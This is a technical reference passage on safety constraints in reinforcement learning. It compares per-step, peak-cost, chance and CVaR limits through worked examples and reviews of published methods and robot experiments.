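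### The almost-sure limit as a budget of zero

A designer can write the almost-sure per-step limit as a constraint on cumulative cost by counting only the part of each cost above τ:

E[Σ [c_t − τ]+] = 0.

A's total clipped excess is 0, B's is 20 − 1 = 19, and C's expected excess is 0.1 × (200 − 1) = 19.9. Again, if the average excess is zero, the excess is zero with probability one. Clipping is essential because without it, each policy's expected sum is 20 − 100 = −80, and all three look equally safe.

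Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, instead give each step a cost of 1 if it breaks its limit and 0 otherwise, and require the total to be zero. They regard the cumulative form as more general because it can express a per-step limit in this way, but per-step limits can't express a cumulative one. Their example is a video game in which the player can survive a certain number of attacks. Since it doesn't matter when the attacks come, there is no correct way to divide the allowance among individual steps.

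The count and the clipped excess permit the same policies only when the total must be exactly zero. Suppose the limit is an expected total of 0.1. B's count is 1 and C's is 0.1, so only C passes. Under the clipped excess, C is far over the limit, but a policy that took B's severe step in one episode out of 190 would pass, because the step's excess is 19 and 19/190 = 0.1. Any limit above zero therefore lets some episodes offset others, and a trained policy rarely reaches exactly zero.

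### Why a zero budget is hard to train

No policy can stay strictly below the limit of a clipped constraint, so the Slater condition fails and many guarantees for methods that adjust λ don't apply.

The methods may still work. In the shortcut example, the shortcut has a clipped excess of 19 and the lapses have none. If λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per unit of excess, it goes up by 0.19 each round and reaches 1.71 after nine rounds. The shortcut's penalty is then 19 × 1.71, or about 32.5, which is more than its reward of 30, so the agent stops taking it. The excess is never negative, so λ can't fall again and the policy doesn't swing back and forth.

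Sometimes no finite penalty is large enough to prevent every violation. Suppose that driving x above a speed limit adds x to the cost and earns a reward of 2√x. If each unit of cost is penalized by λ, the agent does best by exceeding the limit by 1/λ², which shrinks as λ rises but never reaches zero. The excess is 0.01 when λ is 10 and 0.0001 when λ is 100.

When there are finitely many states and actions and at least one policy meets the limit, linear programming theory guarantees that some finite λ is enough to enforce it, but that λ may be very large. If an action earns 1 and leads to an excess of 1 in one episode out of a thousand, λ has to exceed 1,000 before the agent gives the action up. At the same learning rate as before, each round adds 0.00001 to λ, so reaching 1,000 would take 100 million rounds.

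### Safe actions that lead to traps

A designer who knows the environment can take a more direct approach and work out in advance which actions are safe. As with an almost-sure budget, this means checking the cost of each action and looking ahead for dead ends.

Suppose a delivery van at a crossroads can take the main road or the hill road. The main road costs 0.5 and always leads to the yard, where parking costs nothing. The hill road costs nothing, but 1% of the time the van skids onto an icy slope instead of reaching the yard. On the slope it can brake, which costs 3, or steer into a barrier, which costs 5.

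Zuo and colleagues, in their paper on step-wise constraints, define safe actions by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action is safe if its cost is within the limit and every state it could lead to still has a safe action:

safe actions in s at step t = all a with c(s, a) ≤ τ such that every possible next state has a safe action at step t + 1.

After the last step, every state counts as safe. With τ = 1, this gives:

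| State | Action | Cost | Next | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | Park | 0 | End | Yes |
| Slope | Brake | 3 | End | No, exceeds the limit |
| Slope | Steer into barrier | 5 | End | No, exceeds the limit |
| Crossroads | Main road | 0.5 | Yard | Yes |
| Crossroads | Hill road | 0 | Yard or slope | No, the slope has no safe action |

Under the limit, the van must always take the main road and incur a cost of 0.5. If it took the hill road and braked whenever it skidded, its average cost would be 0.03. The limit therefore prevents any step from costing 3 but makes the average cost about seventeen times as high.

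Xiong and colleagues use a similar recursion and call a state potentially unsafe if no action there can rule out a later violation. Their example is a self-driving car that has to slow down or change direction well before it reaches the danger.

Under this limit, the agent doesn't need to remember how much cost it has accumulated, as it would under an almost-sure budget. The van's safe actions at the crossroads are the same whether its accumulated cost is 0 or 50. Once the designer has removed the unsafe actions, the rest is an ordinary Markov decision process, which needs no multiplier or random choice of actions. Wachi and colleagues consider limits on single steps easier to handle than cumulative ones, in both theory and practice.

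### Limiting the highest cost in an episode

The recursion isn't practical for a walking robot with continuous positions and no list of possible next states. Training with a separate constraint for each step also works poorly, because the computation grows nearly as the cube of the episode's length, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Their method, State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), instead limits the highest cost in the episode.

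The agent keeps a record M of the highest cost so far and counts only increases in it, D_t = [c_t − M_t]+. If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 2 and 1, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0, 1.5 and 0. They sum to 2, the highest cost. Since the increases add up over the episode just as ordinary costs do, Zhao and colleagues could adapt the approach of CPO, a method for cumulative budgets, to a new constraint:

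E[max_t c_t] ≤ τ.

A's expected maximum is 0.2, B's is 20, and C's is 0.1 × 200 = 20. With τ = 1, B and C both fail, whenever their severe steps occur. This constraint is stricter than the expected per-step limit, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a rewriting of that limit. With random timing, B meets the expected per-step limit but fails this constraint.

Good steps can't lower an episode's maximum cost, so an agent can't use them to offset a severe violation in the same episode. It can still offset the violation with good episodes, because the constraint averages the maximum over episodes. For example, a policy that incurs a single cost of 200 in every 200th episode and no other costs has an expected maximum of 1, so it satisfies a limit of 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in expectation, and they recommend adding a separate monitor for safety-critical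 uses.

Keeping a record of the highest cost so far also makes training harder. Once the highest cost has occurred, all later increases are zero, so the network that predicts future increases trains mostly on zeros and learns poorly. Zhao and colleagues discard enough zeros to leave equal numbers of zero and nonzero examples. When they left this step out on a drone task, the agent got less reward and its cost stayed higher.

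They tested SCPO on 14 tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazards or touching pillars. A hazard's cost rises with how far inside it the robot is, and each step in contact with a pillar costs 1. These are the results for the tasks with eight obstacles, apart from those with a robot arm and a humanoid:

| Robot and obstacles | Reward, CPO | Reward, SCPO | Cost per episode, CPO | Cost per episode, SCPO |
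|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, hazards | 2.64 | 2.58 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Point, pillars | 2.64 | 2.42 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Swimmer, hazards | 2.63 | 2.56 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Drone, hazards | 2.42 | 2.38 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Ant, hazards | 2.61 | 2.59 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Walker, hazards | 2.62 | 2.58 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

SCPO reduced the cost by between 52% and 93% and the reward by between 1% and 9%. It also had a lower cost on all six tasks than a method that adjusts λ, again with slightly less reward. Larger penalties reduced that method's cost but slowed its learning.

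These figures are averages over only two training runs. They also don't show which policies a limit on the maximum cost rules out but a budget allows, because Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero for every method. When no cost can be negative, a maximum of zero and a total of zero permit the same policies. CPO and SCPO therefore had equivalent constraints. SCPO came closer to satisfying them, but neither method did, and SCPO's point robot still touched a pillar for about one step in every four episodes.

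### When the agent can still gain from breaking the limit

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that when the expected peak cost is limited, methods that penalize cost with a multiplier λ can fail to find the best policy, even if the Slater condition holds. In their example, the agent can stop, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, or continue to the same choice again, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4.

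Stopping immediately keeps the peak at zero, which is below the limit. Among policies that continue with the same probability every time, the best continues with probability 0.8 and earns about 25.7. Calculating the best achievable reward from the penalty weights instead gives 64.8. This difference, called a duality gap, means that no penalty weight leads the agent to the best policy of this kind.

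The gap closes if the agent can make a single random choice at the start and stick to it. If it continues forever in 80% of episodes, for a reward of 80 each, and stops immediately in the rest, for a reward of 4 each, its expected reward is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8. Its expected peak is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In this example, the gap comes from considering only policies without memory.

The example also shows that a limit on the expected peak can allow most episodes to exceed that limit. Under both policies, 80% of episodes have a peak of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4. An almost-sure limit would make the agent stop immediately and earn 4.

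The training method introduces a further average, because it estimates the future peak as the larger of the current cost and the expected peak from the next state. Suppose the current step costs 1 and the next costs 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the estimate is the larger of 1 and 0.25 × 4, which is 1. The true expected peak is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75. The estimate is exact when nothing is random, but here it would satisfy a limit of 1 even though the cost can reach 4.

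Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' agent works on either reward or peak cost at each update, depending on which of two scaled measures is larger, so it needs no penalty weight on cost. When they varied gravity in later tests on CartPole, this agent kept its peak cost below the limit of 2, while the agent with a limit on cumulative cost did not. In both CartPole and HalfCheetah, two methods that limit peak cost earned more reward in training than the method that limits cumulative cost. So a limit on peak cost doesn't always reduce the reward a trained agent earns, though this comparison is small.

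*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a related idea on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which were designed for cumulative limits. Its methods learn from a safety signal at each step, under a constraint on survival. One of them had the best overall balance between reward and violations. On CarButton, however, a version with a fixed penalty either exceeded the task's cumulative limit or lost most of its reward, so a safety signal at each step doesn't necessarily keep the total at the level a designer wants.

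### Learning which actions are safe

An agent that doesn't know the environment will sometimes break a per-step limit before it learns to avoid doing so. To measure this, Xiong and colleagues add up the clipped excess of every step in every episode:

step-wise violation = Σ_k Σ_t [c_t − τ]+,

where k is the episode. Policy B, whose strong violation is zero, has a step-wise violation of 19 per episode, or 190,000 over 10,000 episodes.

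Xiong and colleagues' agent begins by treating every state as safe. It keeps a deliberately low estimate of each state's cost and records which states have followed each action. Before every episode, it applies the backward recursion to these estimates and records. As the estimates improve, it rules out more actions. The agent doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist from the starting state.

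Zuo and colleagues also start without a known safe policy, but they let the cost depend on the action and the step as well as the state, so the agent has more to learn and the bound is larger. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the total number of steps. The bounds omit constants and logarithms, and costs lie between 0 and 1.

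| | Xiong and colleagues | Zuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost depends on | State | State, action and step |
| Known in advance | The limit τ | The limit τ |
| Step-wise violation | √(S × T) + S²AH² | √(S × A × H × T) + S²AH² |
| If every excess is at least Δ | S/Δ + S²AH² | SAH/Δ + S²AH² |

Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than √(S × T) on every problem if it also keeps its loss of reward reasonably small.

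The bound improves when all excesses are large because large excesses take fewer visits to detect. The agent needs roughly 1/Δ² visits to distinguish an excess of Δ from noise, and each visit adds Δ to the violation. An excess of 0.1 takes about 100 visits to detect and adds about 10 to the violation in total, while an excess of 0.01 takes about 10,000 visits and adds about 100.

The fixed part, S²AH², comes from actions that lead somewhere new, each of which may trap the agent for the rest of the episode. With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, this part is 40,000. In Xiong and colleagues' bound, the part that grows would not reach that size until about 16 million episodes. The fixed part is a worst case and probably far too pessimistic, but it means the bound guarantees little about early training.

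Rare traps take especially long to find. Zuo and colleagues define a measure of how hard it is to rule out each unsafe action, and we can apply it to the van. Suppose that, in their units, braking and steering into the barrier each exceed the limit by only 0.1. Ruling out each action takes on the order of 100 attempts, or 200 for both. The van reaches the slope on only one trip in a hundred, so it needs about 20,000 trips on the hill road. Zuo and colleagues prove that some delay of this kind is unavoidable.

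Removing unsafe actions can also remove some of the randomness in what happens next, which makes the rewards of the remaining actions easier to learn. If the total reward doesn't vary under any safe policy, the agent's loss of reward grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

Zuo and colleagues limit the average cost of each action in each state. This catches an agent that chooses an action with a known severe cost, even if it rarely does so. But an action that costs 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise has an average cost of 0.1, so it passes a limit of 0.5. The method therefore allows a normally harmless action that sometimes, by bad luck, has a severe cost, as long as its average cost is low enough.

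In experiments on small problems, Xiong and colleagues compared their agent with three methods for cumulative constraints. Their agent's reward approached the highest an agent can earn without entering unsafe states, while the other methods approached the best reward under their own looser constraint. They didn't plot lost reward, because an agent that breaks the per-step limit can earn more than the best safe policy, and its lost reward would then be negative.

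An agent needs prior knowledge to avoid all violations during training. The survey by Zhao and colleagues finds that every guarantee of zero violations during training relies on assumptions about the environment, such as equations for the robot's motion or a simulator. One method in the survey tests each action in a simulator one step ahead and replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. Such corrections can increase cost when the model is wrong. In the SCPO experiments on the swimmer task with eight hazards, an agent whose safety layer used a linear estimate of cost had a cost of 9.6 per episode, compared with 0.48 for an agent with no safety constraint.

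### What the limit costs

Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually reduce reward. A per-step limit is particularly rigid. If the limit is 1, it forbids a step with a cost of 1.01, however much reward that step would bring. A budget on expected cumulative cost can still allow such a step occasionally.

The limit may also be impossible to meet. If the main road cost 1.5 instead of 0.5, the van would have no safe action at the crossroads, and no policy would meet the limit. The designer would have to raise τ or accept some probability of a violation. The same would happen if every road carried a one-in-a-million chance of skidding, because the recursion does not weight outcomes by their probability.

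A per-step limit also gives no guidance once a violation is unavoidable. When no action appears safe, the algorithms of Xiong and colleagues and of Zuo and colleagues both ignore cost and choose the action with the highest estimated reward. A van that learned this way would steer into the barrier, at a cost of 5, if that earned slightly more reward than braking. For real use, a designer would want a separate rule that chooses the least harmful action.

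The biggest weakness of a per-step limit is that it does little to control total harm. In the shortcut example, a limit of τ = 1 rules out the shortcut but allows a lapse at each of the other 99 steps. The agent then does 99 units of harm, nearly five times the budget of 20, and earns a reward of 99, which is more than it earns under the budget alone.

A stricter limit would control the total, but only by forbidding far more. *MDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several constraints at once, shows that a per-step limit guarantees a discounted budget d if it is at most (1 − γ) × d. For d = 20 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.2, the same as an even share of the undiscounted budget over 100 steps. A limit that low rules out every lapse. No τ allows 20 lapses but no more, since a limit of at least 1 permits all 99 and a lower one permits none. To stop the agent at 20, the designer has to keep a budget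 as well.

SCPO's results with a humanoid robot show a mild form of this problem. The robot had the lowest cost per step of any method but a higher total cost than several others. Zhao and colleagues explain that it took more cautious routes around the hazards, so its episodes lasted longer and small costs had more time to add up.

The effect of the limit also depends on how long a step is. Suppose the limit τ is 1, and a robot presses too hard on someone's arm for one second, with a total cost of 5. If the robot makes one decision per second, the whole cost falls in one step and breaks the limit. If it makes ten decisions per second, the same push is spread over ten steps with a cost of 0.5 each, and all of them pass. A designer who speeds up the controller therefore has to reduce τ in proportion, whereas a budget for the whole episode can stay the same.

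## Do chance constraints and CVaR rule out offsetting?

The delivery van in the previous section has no safe route if every road carries even a one-in-a-million risk of skidding. A chance constraint avoids this problem by letting a policy fail with some small probability δ. An almost-sure limit is the case δ = 0. A CVaR limit caps the average cost of the worst outcomes. A designer can apply either limit to the total cost of an episode or to its most costly step, and this choice mostly determines which kinds of offsetting remain possible.

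### Limiting how often an episode goes wrong

A chance constraint on the total cost requires

P(Σ c_t > d) ≤ δ.

With d = 20 and δ = 0.1, policies A and B satisfy the chance constraint because their total cost is always exactly 20. C also satisfies it, because it goes over budget in one episode out of ten, the most that δ allows. C would still satisfy it if those episodes had a total cost of 200 million instead of 200, whereas a budget on the expected total would rule that out.

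A chance constraint limits how often an agent exceeds the budget but not by how much, and an agent can exploit this. In the shortcut example, the shortcut has a reward of 30 and a cost of 20, and each of 99 possible lapses has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent may exceed it in 10% of episodes. In the other 90%, the best policy commits ten lapses, for a reward and cost of 10. In the 10% that go over budget, extra cost doesn't affect the constraint, so the agent takes the shortcut and commits all 99 lapses, for a reward of 129 and a cost of 119. The average reward is 21.9 and the average cost is 20.9. The standard constraint would keep the average cost at or below 10, so a chance constraint can permit more harm.

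The designer can apply the limit to single steps instead:

P(c_t > τ for at least one t) ≤ δ.

This is a joint chance constraint, because it covers all the steps of an episode together. With τ = 1 and δ = 0.1, it rejects B, which has a severe step in every episode. C still passes, because it has a severe step in only one episode in ten and a cost of 200 counts the same as 1.01. A policy with a single cost of 1.01 in every fifth episode would fail, although it does far less harm than C.

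For some failures, severity hardly matters. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how ground operators decided whether to correct the course of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity before each entered the atmosphere. The operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a fixed threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A failed landing loses the whole rover, so they had little reason to distinguish between crashes by severity.

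### From separate limits to a joint one

A designer could also limit the probability of a severe cost at each step separately. Suppose this limit is 1%. If B's severe step is equally likely to be any of the 100 steps, each step has a 1% chance of being severe, so B meets the limit even though every episode contains a violation.

| Policy, with random timing | P(severe cost at a given step) | P(severe cost at any step) | P(total above 20) |
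|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Separate limits can still guarantee a joint one if they are strict enough. For two events, the probability that at least one happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so it is never more than the sum. The same is true for any number of events, a fact known as Boole's inequality. Let I_t be 1 if the cost at step t exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Then

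P(at least one severe step) ≤ Σ P(c_t > τ) = E[Σ I_t].

The last expression is the expected number of severe steps. If it is at most δ, the joint constraint holds. A limit of 0.01 at each of 100 steps allows a sum of 1, so the joint probability can be as high as 1, as it is in B. A limit of 0.001 at each step, which B exceeds, guarantees a joint probability of at most 0.1.

The individual limits don't have to be equal. A lander, for example, might need most of its allowance in the final descent. An article in Tech Briefs about this line of work calls dividing a joint limit among individual ones "risk allocation". If the designer limits only the sum, the agent can decide where to take its risks, and safe steps leave more of the allowed probability of failure for dangerous ones. This is also a kind of offsetting, but it is usually welcome because the limit on the probability of failure for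 the whole episode stays the same.

The expected number of severe steps is also much easier to optimise. It adds up over an episode just as ordinary costs do, so a method can apply a penalty λ for each severe step. The probability of at least one severe step doesn't add up in this way, and Wachi and colleagues observe that most research therefore relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Ono and colleagues find the best policy for a given λ by working backwards from the last step, then search for the right λ. The search typically took 10 to 30 rounds, and their Mars simulations had four million possible states at each time step. Their method needs a model of how the spacecraft moves, including the probabilities of disturbances.

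The bound is conservative because it counts an episode with several severe steps several times. This makes little difference if violations at different steps are independent. With a probability of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the sum is 0.1 and the true probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.095. Ono and colleagues report that the gap then shrinks with the square of the limit, and for a limit of 0.01 it is about 0.00005. But the gap can be very large when violations come in bursts, as in the earlier example with 50 unsafe steps per burst.

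The bound is exact if the first violation ends the episode, or if the designer counts only the first severe step in each episode. With only the first step counted, however, the agent would have no reason to avoid a second one, just as it had no reason to limit its cost once it was over budget in the shortcut example. Counting every severe step is stricter than the joint constraint requires, but it still discourages harm after the first violation.

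### Training and testing for a probability

In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) train an agent to keep a whole episode free of violations with a required probability. During training they penalise the number of violations, because a count gives the agent more information than a yes or no for each episode. They also let the designer specify the required level of confidence in the result.

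Their test starts by treating every possible share of clean episodes as equally likely, then updates these beliefs after each episode. If s episodes in a row are clean, the confidence that the true share is at least p is 1 − p^(s+1). This gives the number of clean episodes needed for 95% confidence:

| Required share of clean episodes | Clean episodes needed, with no violations |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28 |
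| 99% | 298 |
| 99.9% | 2,994 |

A single violation raises the first figure from 28 to 44. Belzner and Wirsing also use this confidence to steer training, so that the agent concentrates on reward when confidence is high and on avoiding violations when it is low.

Testing a limit on the probability of failure is easier than testing a limit on mean cost, because an episode with an enormous cost counts as only one failure. If a policy causes a disaster in one episode out of a thousand, 100 test episodes may not include one, but the policy can still meet a 10% limit on failures. This also makes the constraint weaker, since it ignores how severe the disaster is.

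For limits on the total cost, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the running cost to what the agent observes, much as Sauté RL does with the remaining budget. They then penalise only episodes that go over budget. Which constraint this enforces depends on the form of the penalty:

| Penalty for an episode over budget | What it limits |
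|---|---|
| The same for every such episode | The probability of going over budget |
| Proportional to the excess | The expected excess, E[[Σ c_t − d]+] |
| Infinite | Both, to zero |

Jiang and colleagues prove that, for each size of penalty, the resulting policy is optimal under some value of the corresponding limit. They don't show how to choose the penalty for a particular limit, such as 10%, and sometimes there is no good choice. In the shortcut example with a budget of 10, going over budget raises the reward from 10 to 129. The agent therefore goes over budget in every episode if the fixed penalty is below 119, and never does if it is above 119. Only at exactly 119 is the agent indifferent, and going over budget in 10% of episodes is then one of many equally good choices.

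### A humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a team at Caltech trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the real robots without further training. The team aimed to satisfy a joint chance constraint that allowed a violation probability of 0.1 per episode for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone.

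When the team trained on the joint constraint directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because each episode gave only one yes-or-no result. They therefore limited the expected number of unsafe states, using the small credit for safe states described earlier. A humanoid episode has 500 steps, so each safe state earns a credit of up to 0.1/500 = 0.0002. Nine episodes that earn full credit offset one episode with a single unsafe state. The team also reduced the credit near the edge of the safe region, which encourages the robot to keep away from the edge.

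Their training method doesn't need a penalty weight λ. At each update, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, proposes a change to the policy. The method estimates how the change would affect the safety cost, and accepts the change if it would use up no more than a fixed fraction of the remaining safety margin. This condition is stricter for larger changes. If the proposed change fails the condition, the method replaces it with the nearest change that meets it. If the policy is already over the safety limit, each update has to reduce the excess by the same fraction.

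The team prove that, with high probability, every policy in a training run stays within the limit, to within an error that depends on the quality of the estimates. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess gradually shrinks over later policies to the size of this error. This guarantee is stronger than a bound on the plain sum of violations, which would let very safe policies cancel out unsafe ones. The proof uses Boole's inequality again, but across updates. If the estimates at each update have a one-in-a-million chance of being badly wrong, the chance that this happens at least once in 6,000 updates is at most 0.6%.

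The humanoid learned three skills:

| Task | What counts as safe |
|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure between the feet's contact points |
| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high |

In walking, the method had far fewer episodes with a violation than plain PPO and eventually earned about the same reward. In squatting, it was safer than both CPO and a method that adjusts λ. It performed better than CPO and about as well as the method that adjusts λ. PPO with a fixed penalty for violations did about as well as the new method when the penalty was a suitable size, but that size depended heavily on the task.

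The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The new policy got about as much reward as PPO and had a low violation rate throughout training. PPO violated the constraint more often, even though it also had safety penalties, and its training became unstable when the team increased those penalties. On the real drone, the new policy avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

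These results are averages over five training runs per task. The team measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the quantity that a joint chance constraint limits. But they reported it only as curves and did not state whether the final rates met the limits of 10% and 5%.

The theory doesn't establish that they did. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at the last of 500 steps has less than 1% of the weight of a violation at the first. When the discounted constraint holds, the theorem bounds the probability of a violation at about 3 for the humanoid and about 115 for the drone, whose episodes have 1,000 steps. Both bounds are above 1, so they guarantee nothing. The actual distortion is probably much smaller, because the training code estimates future costs from states throughout the episode, in stretches of 24 or 32 steps.

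The theory also guarantees only slow progress towards safety for the humanoid. With the team's settings, each update has to remove only 0.001% of any excess, which adds up to about 6% to 8% over a training run. The team acknowledge that the policies were much safer in practice than the theory guarantees, and that the experiments didn't meet some of the theory's assumptions.

The safety cost doesn't reflect severity well either. For the drone, any position within 10 cm of an obstacle or the arena's edge is unsafe and costs about 1 per step, and a collision ends the episode. A drone that flies into an obstacle at 2 metres per second is inside this margin for about five steps, for a cost of about 5. One that hovers inside the margin for a fifth of a second, without touching anything, has a cost of about 20. The joint chance constraint would count each as one violation. Ending the episode still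 discourages collisions, because the drone loses any reward it could have earned afterwards.

### Averaging over the worst episodes

CVaR takes severity into account by averaging the cost of the worst outcomes. In this reference, α is the fraction of outcomes included in that average, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 10%. Some papers write this level as 0.9. When α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible cost.

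The usual formula comes from the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give it for rewards. For a cost X, it is

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[[X − ν]+] / α.

The CVaR is the minimum, over all thresholds ν, of ν plus the expected excess cost above ν divided by α. For policy C with α = 0.1, a threshold of 0 gives 0 + 20/0.1 = 200, and a threshold of 100 gives 100 + (0.1 × 100)/0.1 = 200. Every threshold from 0 to 200 gives the same value and any other gives a higher one, so the CVaR is 200.

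| Policy | CVaR of the total cost, α = 0.1 | CVaR of the most costly step, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 200 |

A limit of 20 on the CVaR of the total cost therefore rejects only C. B's 99 harmless steps still offset its severe one, because CVaR averages over episodes after the costs within each episode are added up. A limit of 1 on the CVaR of each episode's highest step cost rejects both B and C.

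Whether a CVaR constraint rules out C depends partly on α. For C's total, the CVaR is 20 when α = 1, 40 when α = 0.5, 100 when α = 0.2, and 200 when α is 0.1 or less. A designer who chose α = 0.5 and a limit of 40 would accept C.

A CVaR constraint also allows some offsetting between episodes, because the worst 10% can include clean episodes that make up for disastrous ones. If a policy costs 200 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, the worst 10% contains nine clean episodes for every disastrous one, so the CVaR is 20. When no cost can be negative, a limit of d on the CVaR of the total allows a cost of s, larger than d, in up to a fraction α × d/s of episodes, while the same limit on the mean allows it in up to d/s. With α = 0.1, the CVaR limit therefore allows disasters of a given size at most one tenth as often as the limit on the mean.

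The same is true of single steps. A limit of 1 on the expected cost of the worst step allowed a cost of 200 in one episode out of 200. If the limit applies instead to the CVaR of the worst step's cost, with α = 0.1, the agent can still incur a cost of 200 in one episode out of 2,000.

Each constraint leads to a different best policy in the shortcut example with a budget of 10:

| What must be within budget | Best policy | Average reward | Average cost |
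|---|---|---|---|
| The mean total | Shortcut in half of episodes | 15 | 10 |
| The total in at least 90% of episodes | Ten lapses in 90%; shortcut and all 99 lapses in 10% | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| The CVaR of the total, α = 0.1 | Ten lapses in every episode | 10 | 10 |
| The total in every episode | Ten lapses in every episode | 10 | 10 |

The limit on CVaR has the same effect here as an almost-sure limit. Taking the shortcut in 5% of episodes would use the whole allowance for the worst 10%, so all other episodes would have to be free of harm. To achieve that, the agent would have to give up far more reward than the shortcut brings in.

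Tetteh and Fleming measured the average cost of trained agents' worst ten episodes out of 100, which is an estimate of this CVaR. On navigation tasks, several policies that met the budget of 25 on average would have failed the same limit on CVaR. The worst of them came from a method that penalises the tail of predicted costs, so accounting for the tail in training doesn't necessarily produce a policy with a small tail.

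### Training with a limit on CVaR

For a fixed threshold ν, the formula turns a limit on CVaR into a limit on an expected value, which existing methods can handle. Du and colleagues list Chow and colleagues (2017) among those who developed learning methods for CVaR constraints. Such a method can adjust the policy, the threshold ν and the Lagrange multiplier λ together, as follows.

The agent incurs no penalty until its total cost reaches ν. Each unit of cost beyond ν adds a penalty of λ/α, which is 10λ when α = 0.1. The method raises ν if more than a fraction α of episodes exceed it and lowers ν if fewer do, which moves ν towards the start of the tail. It raises λ when the estimated CVaR is above the limit and lowers λ when the estimate is below.

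The agent needs to know how much cost it has already incurred, since a lapse adds no penalty when the total is well below ν and a large one when the total is above it. Du and colleagues note that the best policy for the CVaR of the total generally depends on the history of the episode and is hard to compute exactly. Estimating the tail also takes more data than estimating the mean. With α = 0.1, only about ten of every 100 episodes fall in the tail, and with α = 0.01 only about one does.

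The second penalty of Jiang and colleagues is a simpler version of this approach, with ν fixed at the budget d. They call the resulting limit on the expected excess a CVaR constraint, but it isn't a limit on the tail average itself. The two are related, because putting ν = d into the formula shows that

CVaR_α(total) ≤ d + (expected excess)/α.

With a budget of 20 and α = 0.1, an expected excess of 2 over the budget guarantees a CVaR of at most 40. Policy C's expected excess is 0.1 × 180 = 18, so the bound is 200, which equals its CVaR.

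### Taking the tail average at every step

Iterated CVaR applies the tail average repeatedly, working backwards from the end of the episode. In terms of costs, the recursion that Du and colleagues use is

value of action a in state s = c(s, a) + CVaR_α(value of the next state).

The calculation keeps only the worst fraction α of possible next outcomes at every transition. Du and colleagues recommend this method for applications where some states are unacceptable. They consider CVaR of the total better suited to finance, where a bad outcome is expensive but not fatal.

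They illustrate the difference with two medical treatments, using α = 0.05. After the patient starts a treatment, two chance events determine the outcome. Under treatment 1, each event has a 5% chance of going badly, and under treatment 2 each has a 1% chance. The patient dies only if both go badly:

| Outcome | Cost | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Getting better | 0.5 | – | 1.98% |
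| Much better | 0.4 | 9.5% | – |
| Fully cured | 0 | 90.25% | 98.01% |

For treatment 1, the worst 5% consists of the deaths and some of the patients who get much better, so the ordinary CVaR is (0.0025 × 1 + 0.0475 × 0.4)/0.05 = 0.43. Du and colleagues give 0.501 for treatment 2 and conclude that ordinary CVaR favours treatment 1. But they assume that everyone in the worst 5% who doesn't die is getting better, and such patients make up only 1.98% of all patients. The rest of the worst 5% are fully cured and have zero cost, so the correct value is (0.0001 × 1 + 0.0198 × 0.5)/0.05 = 0.2. With these numbers, ordinary CVaR favours treatment 2 as well.

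The iterated calculation for treatment 1 starts after a bad first event. In the worst 5% of outcomes from there, the patient dies, so this state has a value of 1. In the worst 5% of outcomes from the start of treatment, the first event is bad, so treatment 1 also has a value of 1, as if death were certain.

For treatment 2, a bad event accounts for only a fifth of the worst 5%. The remaining four-fifths consists of good events. This gives

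after a bad first event: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

after a good first event: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1

treatment 2: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

A small change to the example makes the two criteria rank the treatments differently. Suppose treatment 2 never fully cures anyone, and its best result is that patients get much better, at a cost of 0.4. Its ordinary CVaR rises to about 0.44, slightly worse than treatment 1's 0.43. Its iterated CVaR rises to about 0.46, still far better than treatment 1's value of 1. Treatment 1 is then better by ordinary CVaR, even though it is 25 times as likely to kill the patient, while treatment 2 is better by iterated CVaR. Du and colleagues' general point is therefore correct, although their numbers don't demonstrate it.

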